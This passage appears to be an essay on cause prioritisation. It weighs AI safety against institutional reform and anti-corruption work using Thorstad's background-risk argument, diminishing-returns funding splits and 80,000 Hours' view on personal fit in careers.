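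GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that even after people lower a probability to allow for their doubts, they should hesitate more to follow the calculation when they are less sure of the reasoning behind the number. Such caution is sensible for anyone who might have overlooked something important, and it counts against every long argument, whether for institutional reform or for AI safety.

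### If other dangers remain

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that for people who care mainly about the distant future, reducing danger is often less valuable the more dangerous the world is. If humanity faces high risks century after century, preventing one catastrophe probably only postpones the end.

Suppose, for example, that people remove the danger from AI completely, but other dangers still have a probability r of causing extinction in each later century. Humanity then survives for an average of (1 − r) ÷ r further centuries, which is 99 if r is 1 per cent and 4 if r is 20 per cent. The same success with AI is therefore worth about 25 times less at the higher risk.

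The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually risky period, after which wiser institutions or aligned AI would keep it safe. In that case r soon falls almost to zero, and surviving the present century is enormously valuable. Thorstad thinks the best defence of the astronomical value of preventing extinction relies on a questionable factual assumption. The reply is convenient, since it requires the risk to be high now and very low for a very long time afterwards, but it may be true of AI in particular. If aligned AI could prevent later wars and pandemics, solving alignment would reduce r as well as remove the danger from AI itself.

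His argument weakens the case based on future generations but not the case based on the deaths of people now alive, so the break-even table does not change. It also gives some support to institutional reform. If bad government is part of what makes later centuries dangerous, reform could lower r, and lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the expected future from 4 centuries to 9. Institutional reform and work on safe AI therefore each make the other more valuable.

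### Dividing the work

Even if one problem clearly ranks higher on this scale, it should not get all the money. Returns usually diminish, and 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. The good done by the next dollar is then k ÷ R, where R is what the problem already receives and k measures how much good each doubling does. If k were three times as large for AI safety as for anti-corruption work, the best way to divide $4 billion would be $3 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for anti-corruption work, because the next dollar would then do the same good in either area.

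A donor with a small sum doesn't have to copy that split. They can give everything to whichever problem currently has less than its share, and which problem that is can change within a few years as other donors move their money. So someone who ranked AI safety far ahead in 2015, when few people funded it, might have less reason to do so now, even if their values and their view of the danger haven't changed.

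Spending against corruption may not have diminishing returns, because where bribery is the norm, one large push may achieve more than many small ones. If so, dividing money evenly among twenty countries would waste most of it, and donors would do better to choose one or two where the government is ready for reform.

For careers, personal fit can matter more than the ranking. 80,000 Hours believes that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical person. Suppose that a typical worker does ten times as much good in AI safety as in fraud investigation. A forensic accountant who is 20 times as effective as the typical fraud investigator, but would be a typical AI safety researcher, would then do twice as much good by continuing to investigate fraud. Fit matters much less for donations, since an accountant's money is as useful to an AI laboratory as anyone else's.

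People should not be too quick to conclude that they belong in their current work, because they tend to stick with what they have already done and underestimate how well they could learn something new. The accountant could also audit AI companies, an option that a comparison of whole causes leaves out.
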